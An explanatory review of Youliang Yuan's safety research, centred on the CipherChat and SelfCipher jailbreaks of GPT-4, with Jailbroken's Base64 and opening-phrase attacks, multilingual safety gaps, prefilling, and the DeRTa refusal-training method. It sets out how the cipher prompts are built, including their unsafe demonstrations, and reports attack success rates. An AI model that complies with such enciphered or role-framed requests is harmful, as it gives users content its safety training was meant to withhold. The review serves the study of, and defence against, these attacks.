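# Youliang Yuan on Cipher Jailbreaks and the Limits of Safety Training

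## Who Youliang Yuan is and what question his work asks

Youliang Yuan, Wenxiang Jiao and colleagues found in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (2023) that GPT-4, a large language model, gave unsafe answers to requests in cipher that it refused when they were written in plain language. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse such requests, but mostly with examples in ordinary language, and the training did not reliably carry over to ciphers the model could read.

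Yuan is a doctoral researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen (CUHK-Shenzhen). His adviser is Pinjia He, whose group works on software engineering, language models and trustworthy AI. According to Yuan's homepage, he took his first degree in physics at Tongji University and a master's in computer science at Wuhan University. He worked on the cipher paper as an intern at Tencent AI Lab, where Zhaopeng Tu supervised him. Jiao was a senior researcher there from 2021 until 2025, when he moved to the social media company Xiaohongshu, according to his site, *LLMs · Agents · Reasoning · Safety*. By November 2025 Yuan was also an intern at Xiaohongshu, with Jiao as his mentor. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), on which Yuan is a corresponding author, still listed his affiliation as CUHK-Shenzhen in June 2026.

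Yuan has written most of his work with the same few people. The *Pinjia He* page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language and computing, lists ten papers that He and Yuan wrote together between 2024 and 2026, and it omits the cipher paper. Nearly everything on record about Yuan's views comes from co-written papers like these, so the claims are his and his co-authors', not his alone. Even *Team of Prof. Pinjia He*, a short undated text he supplied to CUHK-Shenzhen's computing service, uses "we". In it, the group asks why these models are still so easy to misuse after extensive safety training, and how the training could go deeper.

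### How safety training works

OpenAI usually trains its GPT models in two stages, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of internet text. A model with only this training will continue a dangerous text about as readily as a harmless one. In the second stage, OpenAI adjusts the model to produce answers that people prefer.

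Safety training belongs to the second stage, and developers do it in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests, including refusals of harmful ones, and the model trains on these examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's own answers, and an algorithm then makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. In red teaming, testers find harder cases by trying to get harmful output from the model, and developers then train it against the attempts that worked.

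Each of these methods depends on people who read and judge text, so the data tends to be text that people can read easily. Yuan and colleagues start from this point, noting that most safety work deals with inputs and outputs in natural languages such as English and Chinese. They also describe the GPT models as trained mainly on English, though this refers to the training data as a whole. OpenAI keeps its safety training data private, so we can only infer, though reasonably, that GPT-4 learned its refusals mostly from English text.

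### Why jailbreaks succeed

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Users were sharing jailbreaks for OpenAI's ChatGPT on social media soon after its release. Most were tricks found by trial and error. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) set out to explain why they worked.

The attacker in Wei and colleagues' study cannot see the model's internals or training data, and can only rewrite a request that the model refuses and send it through the chat window. The attack succeeds if the model gives an answer on the topic of the original request. The researchers did not grade the answers for accuracy, so their figures measure how often refusal failed, not how much harm an answer could do.

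Wei and colleagues proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives. A chatbot is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set the first two against the third. In one attack, the user tells the model to open its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction is harmless, and in ordinary writing a refusal rarely follows such a phrase, so the model tends to answer the request. They tried this on 32 harmful requests drawn from the red-team tests of OpenAI and of Anthropic, another AI company, and GPT-4 answered 22% of them. When they told the model to open with "Hello!" instead, the figure fell to 6%, close to the 3% it answered with no attack.

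The second cause, mismatched generalization, matters most for Yuan's work. A model's first stage of training uses far larger and more varied data than its safety training does. The model therefore acquires abilities that safety training doesn't cover, and it may respond without its usual caution to requests that use them. The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way to encode data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had apparently been trained on enough Base64 to read requests and write replies in it. When Wei and colleagues gave it the 32 requests in Base64 and asked for replies in Base64, it answered 34% of them.

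GPT-4 also refused the other 66%, so much of the safety training did carry over. When the researchers encoded only the request, GPT-4 answered three of the 32 requests (9%), and when they asked only for an encoded reply, it answered two (6%). The higher rate required both. Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that the opening words of a reply help determine whether the model refuses, an idea close to the one behind Yuan's later work on refusal.

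Attacks that combined several tricks did much better. The strongest got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests. At least one attack succeeded for every request, on both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Claude v1.3 resisted nearly all the role-play attacks, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other attacks still worked on it.

Wei and colleagues argued that size alone would not make a model safer if it were trained in the same way. The conflict between objectives comes from what developers train the model to do, and more data does not remove it. Mismatched generalization might even get worse, because safety training has to cover each new ability. They had some evidence for this from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker OpenAI model that mostly failed to understand the Base64 requests. Of its replies, 91% were confused or off topic, and only 3% were answers of the kind the attacker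 wanted. But greater capability also closed some gaps. One popular role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5-Turbo and on 75% with GPT-4.

Wei and colleagues concluded that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it, and a human reviewer would struggle to do so without help.

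The two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed have become a common starting point for research on jailbreaks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for example, uses mismatched generalization to explain how attacks that a model resists individually can succeed in combination. But the causes are still hypotheses. As outsiders, Wei and colleagues could confirm them only indirectly, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the reasons safeguards fail under particular attacks as insufficiently understood.

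Yuan and co-authors present the cipher paper as confirming and extending the findings on mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken*. In that earlier paper, Wei and colleagues had tried a few encodings among 30 attacks. Yuan's team built a test framework, CipherChat, around ciphers alone and ran it in English and Chinese on 11 categories of unsafe request. They also claimed, as *Jailbroken* had not, that models seem to have a "secret cipher" of their own, which a prompt can call up even when all the text is in plain language. They named this kind of prompt SelfCipher.

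In line with the argument for parity, they suggest that developers apply the usual methods, from supervised examples to red teaming, to enciphered text as well. This would presumably help with the ciphers that developers think to include. But if Wei and colleagues are right that more capable models can read a wider range of things, developers will never be able to include every cipher.

### From refusing requests to noticing danger

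Yuan's next safety papers were also about refusal. He and his co-authors compared models' safety across ten languages with a benchmark called XSafety, and used Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa) to teach models to refuse partway through an answer. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) then studied models that use software tools on a user's behalf, which can cause harm indirectly or over several steps. Their training dataset, ToolSafety, presented at the EMNLP conference, has 5,668 examples of direct harm, 4,311 of indirect harm and 4,311 of multi-step harm. Two small open models trained on it stayed safe in the indirect and multi-step cases but became slightly less helpful, and they remained somewhat vulnerable to jailbreak prompts and changes of language.

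A paper on mathematics also concerns what a training signal fails to cover. Developers often train models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found that a model trained this way often reached the right answer by unsound reasoning, and sometimes jumped to it with no derivation. They suspect it had memorized many of the answers. When they also rewarded the reasoning, scoring each solution against a rubric for that problem, these jumps fell by 71%. Yuan is the first author of the version published at the ACL conference in 2026.

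A model can refuse only when someone has asked it for something. Yuan's other recent line of work studies whether models can warn people without being asked, since people in danger often do not know it and so do not know to ask. *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS, introduced PaSBench, a set of 416 scenarios in which an everyday risk is building up, such as someone picking wild mushrooms to eat. Of these, 128 are short sequences of images and 288 are written logs of a person's activities. The model receives the observations and a standing instruction to act as a reminder assistant, and it has to warn of the risk without a request from the user. The researchers tested 36 models, running each one 16 times on every scenario it could take. Google's Gemini-2.5-pro, among the best, identified the right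 risk in 71% of its runs on images and 64% on text.

Their other main figure is that top models "miss 45-55% risks in repeated trials", meaning that at least one of the 16 runs went wrong in that share of scenarios. Gemini-2.5-pro could often spot a risk counted as missed, but it didn't do so reliably.

The reason the models were so unreliable is less clear, and Yuan and colleagues give two nearly opposite explanations. In their abstract, they blame unstable reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge. In discussing the main results, they suggest that the main difficulty may be recalling the right safety fact at the right moment, because models built for step-by-step reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1, did notably worse than some ordinary models. *From Sports to Safety* (2026), a later benchmark in the same line, gives the first explanation when it summarizes the PaSBench result, saying that the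 models had the relevant knowledge but still failed to give stable warnings.

Every PaSBench scenario contained a danger, so the test could not measure how often a model would raise a false alarm. Zhao and colleagues, including Yuan, addressed this in PaSBench-Video, published at EMNLP in 2026. Of its 740 videos, 481 lead to an accident and 259 show nothing dangerous. For each accident, the researchers marked when the danger first becomes visible and when the accident begins. On the strictest measure, a model's first warning had to come between these two moments, at least a second before the accident, and name the right source of danger. None of the 13 models managed this in more than 20.0% of the accident videos.

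The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave some warning before the accident in 93.6% of cases, but mostly too early or about the wrong thing. Models that did better on the strictest measure also tended to raise more false alarms (correlation 0.64), so they may have differed mainly in how readily they gave warnings. The setting also mattered a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gave false warnings in 22.7% of safe clips from daily life and 81.9% of safe driving clips. Zhao and colleagues think the models react to how much is going on in a scene without working out whether it will end in harm. That would explain the false warnings in driving clips, where ordinary traffic looks much like the seconds before a collision.

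## Prompting experiments: GPT-4 in cipher

The experiments required no access to GPT-4's internals. Yuan and colleagues varied only the text they sent to the model and counted how often it gave an unsafe answer. In CipherChat, the harmful request and the model's reply are both in cipher rather than ordinary language.

### How CipherChat works

A CipherChat prompt has three parts before the request. The first assigns GPT-4 the role of an expert in a cipher and tells it to converse in that cipher, not to translate. The second explains how the cipher works. The third is a set of demonstrations in cipher, each pairing a request with an unsafe answer. These give the model practice with the cipher and also show it an assistant complying with harmful requests. The researchers then encipher the real request and add it at the end.

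A simple program decoded GPT-4's replies. GPT-4 made small mistakes when it wrote in cipher, so the decoded text often had typos. The researchers found that GPT-4 could decode the replies into smoother text, but this cost more, so they kept using the program.

For English, Yuan and colleagues tried Morse code, ASCII (the standard numbers that computers use for letters) and two old letter-substitution ciphers, Caesar and Atbash. For Chinese, they tried four standard character encodings. To find out which of these GPT-4 could use, human judges read 50 replies in each and counted those that were natural and relevant to the request. The share of valid replies, or validity rate, was 100% for ASCII, 94% for Caesar and 86% for Morse, but only 24% for Atbash. In Chinese, it was 98% for both UTF and Unicode and almost zero for the other two encodings. The researchers reported no safety results for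 the ciphers GPT-4 could not use.

GPT-4 could also do ordinary work in cipher. On 100 everyday tasks from Alpaca, a general set of instructions for language models, it succeeded on 98% in ASCII and 84% in Caesar. It therefore had the ability that mismatched generalization requires, and the remaining question was whether it would also refuse harmful requests in cipher.

### The test items and the judge

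The test items came from *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2023), a benchmark from Tsinghua University. Its developers asked crowd-workers to write prompts likely to draw unsafe replies, and paid double for those that did. Yuan and colleagues took 11 of its 14 categories and sampled 199 items from each. They removed items tied to Chinese culture, then made an English version with Google Translate and corrected it by hand.

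Yuan and colleagues ran each item on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, with three demonstrations in the prompt. Human annotators wrote the unsafe answers in the demonstrations. Every item in a domain used the same three demonstrations, so the result for that domain could depend on how persuasive those three were.

GPT-4 also judged the replies. For each domain, the researchers gave it a yes-or-no question about whether a reply was unsafe in the relevant way. They compared its verdicts with human judgments in the crimes domain and found 96.3% agreement on average. They report no such check for the other ten domains, where the line between safe and unsafe is often harder to draw, so the crimes results are the best supported in the paper.

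### GPT-4's answers about crimes

When the researchers gave GPT-4 the crimes items in plain English, it gave no unsafe answers. Adding the three unsafe demonstrations, also in plain English, raised the unsafety rate to 1.0%, or two of 199 answers. With the full CipherChat prompt, the rate was 55.3% in Morse, 68.3% in ASCII and 73.4% in Caesar. These rates count every reply, including unintelligible ones, so they slightly understate how often GPT-4's intelligible replies were unsafe.

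The rates for crimes were lower in Chinese, at 46.2% for UTF and 10.7% for Unicode. Results from one domain can mislead, because Yuan and colleagues give Unicode's average success rate as 45.2% in their introduction and call it the best of the Chinese ciphers.

The judge decided whether a reply could count as harmful or toxic, but nobody tested whether its advice would work, so an unsafe reply was not necessarily useful. The judge also rated the language of each reply from 1 to 5. ASCII replies averaged 5.0. Caesar, the cipher with the highest unsafety rate, produced some of the roughest text, with an average of 2.9.

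### What "unsafe" covers

According to the abstract, some ciphers got past GPT-4's safety training almost 100% of the time in several domains. The rates were that high for insults, unfairness and mental health, but lower for privacy, requests on unsafe topics, and "reverse exposure", in which the user asks for forbidden information on the pretext of wanting to avoid it.

Most of the high-scoring domains do not involve dangerous knowledge. One insult item is a complaint about a program with no search function and includes a rude remark about programmers. One mental health item comes from a user who has lost all motivation. *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* defines an insulting reply broadly enough to include scorn and sarcasm. In the examples Yuan and colleagues print, GPT-4 with the cipher prompt was abusive about programmers and agreed with the despairing user that life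 was meaningless. The second reply could seriously harm someone in distress, but neither gave the user information that GPT-4 would normally withhold.

Many of these items did not call for a refusal. One question in the physical harm domain is whether long use of a mobile phone is bad for the eyes. GPT-4 answered it without the cipher prompt, but responded with mockery when given the prompt. This failure is more about tone than refusal, and the demonstrations are a likely cause, since the researchers included them partly to get the model to respond "from a negative or toxic perspective". The crimes domain provides better evidence about refusals, although some of its items could also be answered cautiously.

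### Which parts of the prompt matter

To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, the researchers removed the instructions, removed the demonstrations, or replaced the unsafe demonstrations with harmless ones. The table gives GPT-4's unsafety rates for English items about crimes. A dash means that GPT-4 could not produce valid answers. The last row shows SelfCipher, the plain-language variant.

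| Cipher | Full prompt | No instructions | No demonstrations | Safe demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | 55.3% | 60.8% | – | 39.7% |
| Caesar | 73.4% | 52.8% | – | 25.6% |
| ASCII | 68.3% | 57.8% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| SelfCipher | 70.9% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

GPT-4 could evidently read requests encoded in ASCII, and it nearly always handled them safely when the prompt contained no unsafe demonstrations. It gave unsafe answers to 2.0% of the items with safe demonstrations and 6.5% with none. Unsafe demonstrations in plain English also had little effect, producing a rate of 1.0%. Combining ASCII with unsafe demonstrations raised the rate to 68.3%. One reading is that GPT-4 had learned not to copy bad examples in ordinary language, and that this resistance, more than refusal itself, failed to carry over to ASCII.

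The Caesar and Morse results are better evidence that a cipher can weaken refusals by itself. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 25.6% of the items in Caesar and 39.7% in Morse, even with nothing unsafe in the demonstrations. This is consistent with the Base64 result in *Jailbroken*, which Wei and colleagues obtained without demonstrations. It is unclear why GPT-4 was so much safer in ASCII. It was most fluent in ASCII, so it may have recognized harmful requests more easily there, but the experiments do not test this.

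No single part of the prompt explains the results in every cipher. One unsafe demonstration brought the rate above 50% in all three English ciphers. Using five instead of one raised it from 57.8% to 78.9% in ASCII and from 62.8% to 90.0% in Caesar, but lowered it slightly in Morse, from 59.3% to 53.3%. Removing the instructions had a modest effect in English, but in Chinese it cut the UTF rate from 46.2% to 2.5%.

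The researchers also invented two ciphers, one that mapped letters at random and one that substituted Chinese characters. Neither worked, even with more than ten demonstrations. Yuan and colleagues inferred that GPT-4 relied on knowledge of ciphers from pretraining and could not learn a new one from a prompt. By the time they published the paper at ICLR, other researchers had got past safety training with ciphers that swap whole words, so they narrowed their claim to ciphers that work character by character.

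Unfamiliar ciphers failed against GPT-4 only because it could not use them, and this limit seems to have been specific to the models of 2023. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found that newer frontier models can learn arbitrary ciphers from the prompt, with examples where necessary. Communicating in the learned cipher greatly weakened or entirely bypassed their safety training, and the attacks succeeded on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

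### SelfCipher and the "secret cipher"

The SelfCipher prompt tells GPT-4 that it is an expert in a cipher and that the conversation will take place in that cipher, but it never explains the cipher, and the demonstrations, request and reply are all in ordinary language. Even so, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 70.9% of the crimes items in English and 53.3% in Chinese. Without the cipher instructions, which leaves only the unsafe demonstrations and the request, the English rate drops to 1.0%.

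Yuan and colleagues use the term "secret cipher" for a cipher that GPT-4 applies internally to encode the request and decode its answer. They took the idea from other researchers' work on smaller language models, which seemed to process absurd strings of text as meaningful. They present it as a hypothesis, and say in the first version of the paper that they "cannot claim causality".

Their main test changed one term in the prompt. When they replaced the name of the cipher with "English" and left the rest alone, the unsafety rate for English requests fell from 70.9% to 1.0%. Replacing it with "Chinese" cut the rate for Chinese requests from 53.3% to 9.6%. They took this as confirmation that the mention of a cipher was what mattered.

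The test does show that the wording matters, but telling a model that it will communicate in English is not unusual. Showing that ciphers are special requires comparing the prompt with other unusual framings, and the researchers tried a few in preliminary experiments. GPT-4 also gave an unsafe answer when they replaced the cipher's name with a made-up word and when they called it a fake language, but it refused when they called it a human language. They print only one example for each term and give no rates, so the evidence is weak. Still, a made-up word names no cipher, so it is hard to see how it would call up a particular hidden code.

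The researchers give a simpler explanation in the published version. Safety training is mostly in natural language, so telling a model that it is communicating in something else may be enough to get around that training, whatever the text looks like. On this account, GPT-4 is playing a part in a conversation the prompt sets up, where the usual rules seem not to apply and the demonstrations show how the assistant behaves.

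One of GPT-4's mistakes on the everyday tasks fits this account well. GPT-4, given the SelfCipher prompt, had to say whether "That test was a breeze" was positive, negative or neutral. It replied that in the cipher the sentence could mean that a mission had gone easily. It had treated ordinary English as a coded message, much as an actor playing a spy might.

Yuan and colleagues also looked for the cipher directly. In the first version of the paper, they asked GPT-4 for samples of its secret language with English translations, and it produced pairs that matched ROT13, a common form of the Caesar cipher. But the mapping changed from one attempt to the next, and ROT13 is so widespread on the internet that GPT-4 may well have produced it just because it was asked for a secret language. In the published version, they report instead that GPT-4, given the SelfCipher prompt, replied to strings of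 scrambled letters, digits or symbols with more strings in the same style. This shows that GPT-4 could imitate the look of a cipher, but not that the strings meant anything or that it used a code when it answered in plain English.

Role framing therefore explains the results at least as well as a secret cipher, and requires fewer assumptions. A fairer test would keep the same unsafe demonstrations but give GPT-4 other odd roles unrelated to language. If those roles worked equally well, there would be little reason to believe in a hidden code. Either way, SelfCipher is a real jailbreak, and Yuan later used it as one of the attacks to test DeRTa.

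The crimes results don't support the strong claim in Yuan and colleagues' ICLR abstract that SelfCipher "surprisingly outperforms existing human ciphers in almost all cases", though it may have done better in other domains. On the crimes items in English, Caesar did better with GPT-4, at 73.4% against 70.9%, but the difference is five answers out of 199, too small to mean much. The order also depends on the number of demonstrations. In English, SelfCipher came last of the four ciphers with one demonstration, second with three and third with five. Across both languages and both main models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, it had the highest crimes rate in two of four settings.

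### The case for publishing, and the proposed remedy

The paper contains enough detail for readers to repeat the attack. In their ethics statement, the researchers accept that this could help people produce harmful content, but argue that full disclosure is essential because open discussion of weaknesses leads to more robust systems. They also released their code and the models' answers. The project page for RobustNLP's *CipherChat* (2023) labels the release for research use only and asks people not to misuse it. The label is only a request, because the code's MIT license lets anyone use it for almost any purpose.

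The argument for disclosure is stronger here than it would be for a technically difficult attack. The idea was already public, since the computer scientist Boaz Barak had posted earlier in 2023 that one could jailbreak GPT-4 by talking to it in Morse code. Yuan and colleagues mostly added measurements, which developers need in order to know how serious a problem is. This argument is weaker as a defense of releasing a ready-made tool and a collection of unsafe answers. In their ethics statement, the researchers do not discuss a more limited release or mention warning OpenAI beforehand.

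The researchers proposed extending safety training to enciphered text but did not test this. Later work gives reason to doubt that it would help much. In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied language games, which alter the surface of a text by a rule but leave its meaning recoverable. They found that a model with safety training on one form remained vulnerable to even minimal variations of it. If the same is true of ciphers, a developer who trained a model to refuse in one version of the Caesar cipher might have to repeat the training for the next version.

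A different approach is to have the model work out what a request means before deciding how to respond. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method that teaches models the text of their safety rules and how to reason about them before answering. In one example, the o1 model receives a request in ROT13 for help hiding payments from the police. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, recognizes the encoding as an attempt to trick it, checks the rules and refuses. The ability to read ciphers, which made the CipherChat attack possible, helps the model to be safe here. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that a similar method, in which models learn to reason from written guidelines, significantly improved their resistance to unfamiliar kinds of attack.

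The o1 example is a single case that OpenAI chose, and its prompt lacks the unsafe demonstrations that were so important in CipherChat. OpenAI also reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o on a standard benchmark. But Rivasseau's cipher attacks still succeeded against frontier models in 2026, almost two years after OpenAI introduced its method.

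## A language benchmark and a training experiment

GPT-4's failures in cipher depended on a carefully built prompt, which in most cases included unsafe demonstrations. But if safety training is weak outside English, speakers of other languages could get unsafe answers just by writing in their own language. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *All Languages Matter* with the XSafety benchmark. Wenxuan Wang led the work, and Yuan was a co-author.

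### The XSafety benchmark

XSafety covers 14 safety issues, with 200 items for each, in ten languages. Thirteen come from the Tsinghua benchmark that also supplied the CipherChat items. The last, on commonsense knowledge of physical dangers, comes from an English dataset. Wang and colleagues prepared the items much as Yuan's team did for CipherChat, but paid professional translators to correct the machine translations. The translators changed 15.5% of the items in a first round of proofreading and 3.4% in a second. They could also adapt an item if its harm would not make sense in another culture.

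The researchers gave the items to GPT-3.5-Turbo, Google's PaLM-2, Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat and Vicuna, an open model built on an older Meta model. The table gives the unsafety rate for some of the languages, with a dash where a model did not support the language.

| Language | GPT-3.5-Turbo | PaLM-2 | LLaMA-2-Chat | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 10.3% | 14.6% | 6.0% |
| Chinese | 8.1% | 21.6% | 26.5% | 10.6% |
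| Arabic | 9.2% | 17.4% | – | 56.6% |
| French | 13.7% | 15.4% | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| Hindi | 18.3% | 17.0% | 36.5% | 63.2% |
| Japanese | 21.0% | 29.9% | 29.0% | 39.8% |
| Bengali | 37.4% | 21.9% | – | 81.6% |
| Average outside English | 15.9% | 18.7% | 23.6% | 33.4% |

Every model was safest in English. GPT-3.5-Turbo had by far the lowest rate of unsafe responses in English, but it was only slightly safer than PaLM-2 in the other languages.

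Wang and colleagues link the differences between languages to the amount of training text in each. OpenAI has not published these figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the researchers use figures for its predecessor, GPT-3, whose training text was about 93% English and less than 0.01% Bengali. This fits the Bengali result but not all the others. Arabic made up 0.03% of GPT-3's text and Chinese 0.10%, yet GPT-3.5-Turbo was safer in both than in French (1.82%) or German (1.47%). The amount of text therefore can't fully explain the differences, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much safety training the model received in each language.

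### How large the gap really was

GPT-3.5-Turbo judged most of the answers, including its own, and those in other languages were first translated into English with Google Translate. Human annotators checked 1,400 of its verdicts and agreed with 88.5%. An error rate of 11.5% is large compared with the 1.0% figure for English. In a sample of 100 answers on which GPT-3.5-Turbo disagreed with GPT-4, the judge in the cipher experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo was right about 76. Most of GPT-4's mistakes were safe answers that it called unsafe.

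The commonsense items are multiple-choice questions, such as which of two ways to keep warm is dangerous, and a wrong choice counts as an unsafe answer. A model that reads Bengali badly will get more of these wrong even if its safety training works well in Bengali. Commonsense was GPT-3.5-Turbo's worst category. The next worst was goal hijacking, in which the user tells the model to ignore a question and repeat a given sentence, such as one saying that junk food is healthy. Repeating it is a fairly mild failure.

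Wang and colleagues provide a better estimate in an appendix. Two annotators rated 4,000 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-Chat on five issues, leaving out the commonsense items. They judged 2.3% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's English answers unsafe. In the seven other languages they rated, the share ranged from 5.8% in Chinese to 10.6% in Japanese and averaged 8.5%, compared with 13.8% on the full benchmark. Roughly a third of that drop came from replacing the AI judge with people, and the rest mainly from the narrower set of issues. The gap between English and the other languages was therefore real, but about half as large as the main results suggest. The annotators did not rate any Bengali answers, so they did not check the most striking figure in the paper, 37.4%.

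### Asking the model to think in English

Wang and colleagues also tried a remedy that needed no training. They told GPT-3.5-Turbo to think in English and then answer in the user's language. On three issues (crimes, insults and ethics) in four languages, the average unsafety rate fell from 16.8% to 9.7%. In Russian it fell from 13.0% to 2.7%, but in Japanese only from 23.7% to 20.3%.

Wang and colleagues argue that the instruction lets the model's English safety training take effect before it answers. One of the new Chinese replies does open with an apology, as GPT-3.5-Turbo's English refusals usually did. But they did not compare the instruction with another of similar length, so some of the improvement may have come from adding any system message. The three issues also leave out the two categories in which GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst. They acknowledge that the method is not enough to solve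 the problem.

### Where the language gap stands now

The gap was still large in small open models in 2026. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests in ten languages. Llama answered 13% of them in English, 39% in Bengali and 46% in Swahili. Qwen answered 4%, 27% and 56% in the same three languages. Both models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the results do not show how those behave.

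The researchers then used six standard methods to give both models more safety training, but only in English, Chinese and Korean, to see how far it would spread to other languages. It spread very unevenly. Llama's rate in Thai fell from 17% to 3% or less with every method, but in Swahili it fell only to between 19% and 38%, depending on the method. Qwen's Swahili rate barely changed, ending between 44% and 57%.

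Yang and colleagues think the problem is that models learn safety from the surface of the text but process meaning at a deeper level that languages share. Examining the models' internal activity layer by layer, they found that requests in the same language had similar representations in the early and late layers, while requests with the same meaning had similar representations in a layer near the middle, even across languages. Their method, Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment (LASA), trains a small classifier to recognize harmful requests from that middle layer's activity, then trains the model to use the classifier's output when it answers.

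With the same three training languages, LASA cut the Swahili rate to 8% for Llama and 13% for Qwen. On a second, translated set of requests, the rates were 16% and 25%, and two of the standard methods did slightly better than LASA for Llama in Bengali. LASA also relies on the model understanding the language. Among Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the classifier was more accurate in Swahili for models that scored higher on a general knowledge test in that language, though the gains levelled off.

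### Refusal position bias

LASA is meant to help a model recognize a harmful request. Yuan next examined whether a model that fails to do so can still stop after it has begun to answer. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan et al., 2025), presented at the ACL conference, introduced DeRTa to help models do this.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Yuan and his co-authors found that 478 of 480 refusals by LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, began within the first five tokens. They call this refusal position bias and attribute it to the training data, in which refusals nearly always come at the start of a response. A model trained on such data has had little training in refusing after it has begun to answer.

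The count of 478 doesn't prove this by itself. A model that could refuse at any point would also be expected to refuse early, as soon as it recognized a harmful request. To show that a model can't refuse later, researchers have to start it on a harmful answer and see whether it continues. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, did this by writing the first few tokens of a harmful answer for the model, a technique called prefilling. As they supplied more tokens, the share of harmful continuations from safety-trained models rose from near zero to over 50%.

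Qi and colleagues also tested the reverse on Llama-2-7B without safety training, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their test requests. When they made it open with an apology and the words "but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The opening refusal made a model without safety training look almost as safe as one with it, because text that begins by refusing rarely goes on to comply. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little except how its answers open, and comparisons of models before and after the training suggest that this is largely what happens. They call this shallow safety alignment.

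Their explanation is close to Yuan's. People who write training examples do not write harmful answers that break off into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely begins a harmful answer, so training has nothing to correct later in the answer. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue that early tokens also get a stronger training signal because they influence everything after them. This may contribute, but the missing examples seem more important, since the stronger early signal would apply to any training on text, and models learn a great deal about the later parts of answers in other tasks.

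### How DeRTa works

DeRTa needs three things for each training example: a harmful request *q*, a safe answer *s*, and a harmful answer *h* made up of *n* tokens. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

L = − log P(s | q, h₁…hₖ) − Σₜ log P("Sorry" | q, h₁…hₜ₋₁)

P is the probability the model assigns to the text before the bar, given the text after it. The sum runs over every position *t* from 1 to *n*. Because of the minus signs, the loss falls as these probabilities rise.

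The part before the sum is the prefix term. It puts the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer after the request and trains the model to continue with the whole safe answer. The length *k* is random, so the training covers recovery from different points. The sum is the refusal term. At each position in the harmful answer, it trains the model to prefer a refusal token, such as "Sorry", as the next token.

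Suppose the harmful answer is the five tokens "Here is how to begin", and *k* is 3. For the prefix term, the model is given the request and "Here is how", and learns to continue with a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't help with that." For the refusal term, it learns to predict "Sorry" at five points: after the request alone, after "Here", after "Here is", and so on up to "Here is how to".

Suppose the model starts with the typical refusal position bias, giving "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 at the first position but 0.1 at each of the other four. With natural logarithms, the first position adds about 0.1 to the loss and each of the others about 2.3, for a total of 9.3. Training would therefore act almost entirely on the later positions, which ordinary refusal examples never reach. If it raised those four probabilities to 0.5, the total would drop to 2.9.

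The harmful tokens appear in the formula only after the bar, as context for the model's predictions. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to predict every token of the answer. If DeRTa did this with the harmful answer, it would teach the model to write "Here is how to begin" in reply to a harmful request, which is the behaviour it is meant to prevent. DeRTa therefore leaves these tokens out of the loss, so the model learns how to respond to harmful text without learning to produce it.

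The prefix term trains the model to write a complete, coherent refusal, but each example contains only one switch from harm to safety. The refusal term provides a switch at every position, though it trains only one word of each refusal.

Qi and colleagues independently developed a method that resembles using the prefix term alone. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals that followed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued it in 57.0% of cases, while the retrained model did so in 4.5%.

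### What DeRTa achieved

Yuan and his co-authors tested DeRTa on models from the LLaMA3 and Mistral families under six kinds of attack. The 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA3 had an average attack success rate of 70.6% with standard safety training and 8.8% with DeRTa. For the SelfCipher attack, the rate fell from 51.5% to 0.0%.

These effects are large, but each attack consisted of a single exchange, so the experiments don't show whether a user could wear down the model's refusals over several turns. This is a serious gap for a method about stopping partway, because harm in a long conversation may build up through answers that each look acceptable.

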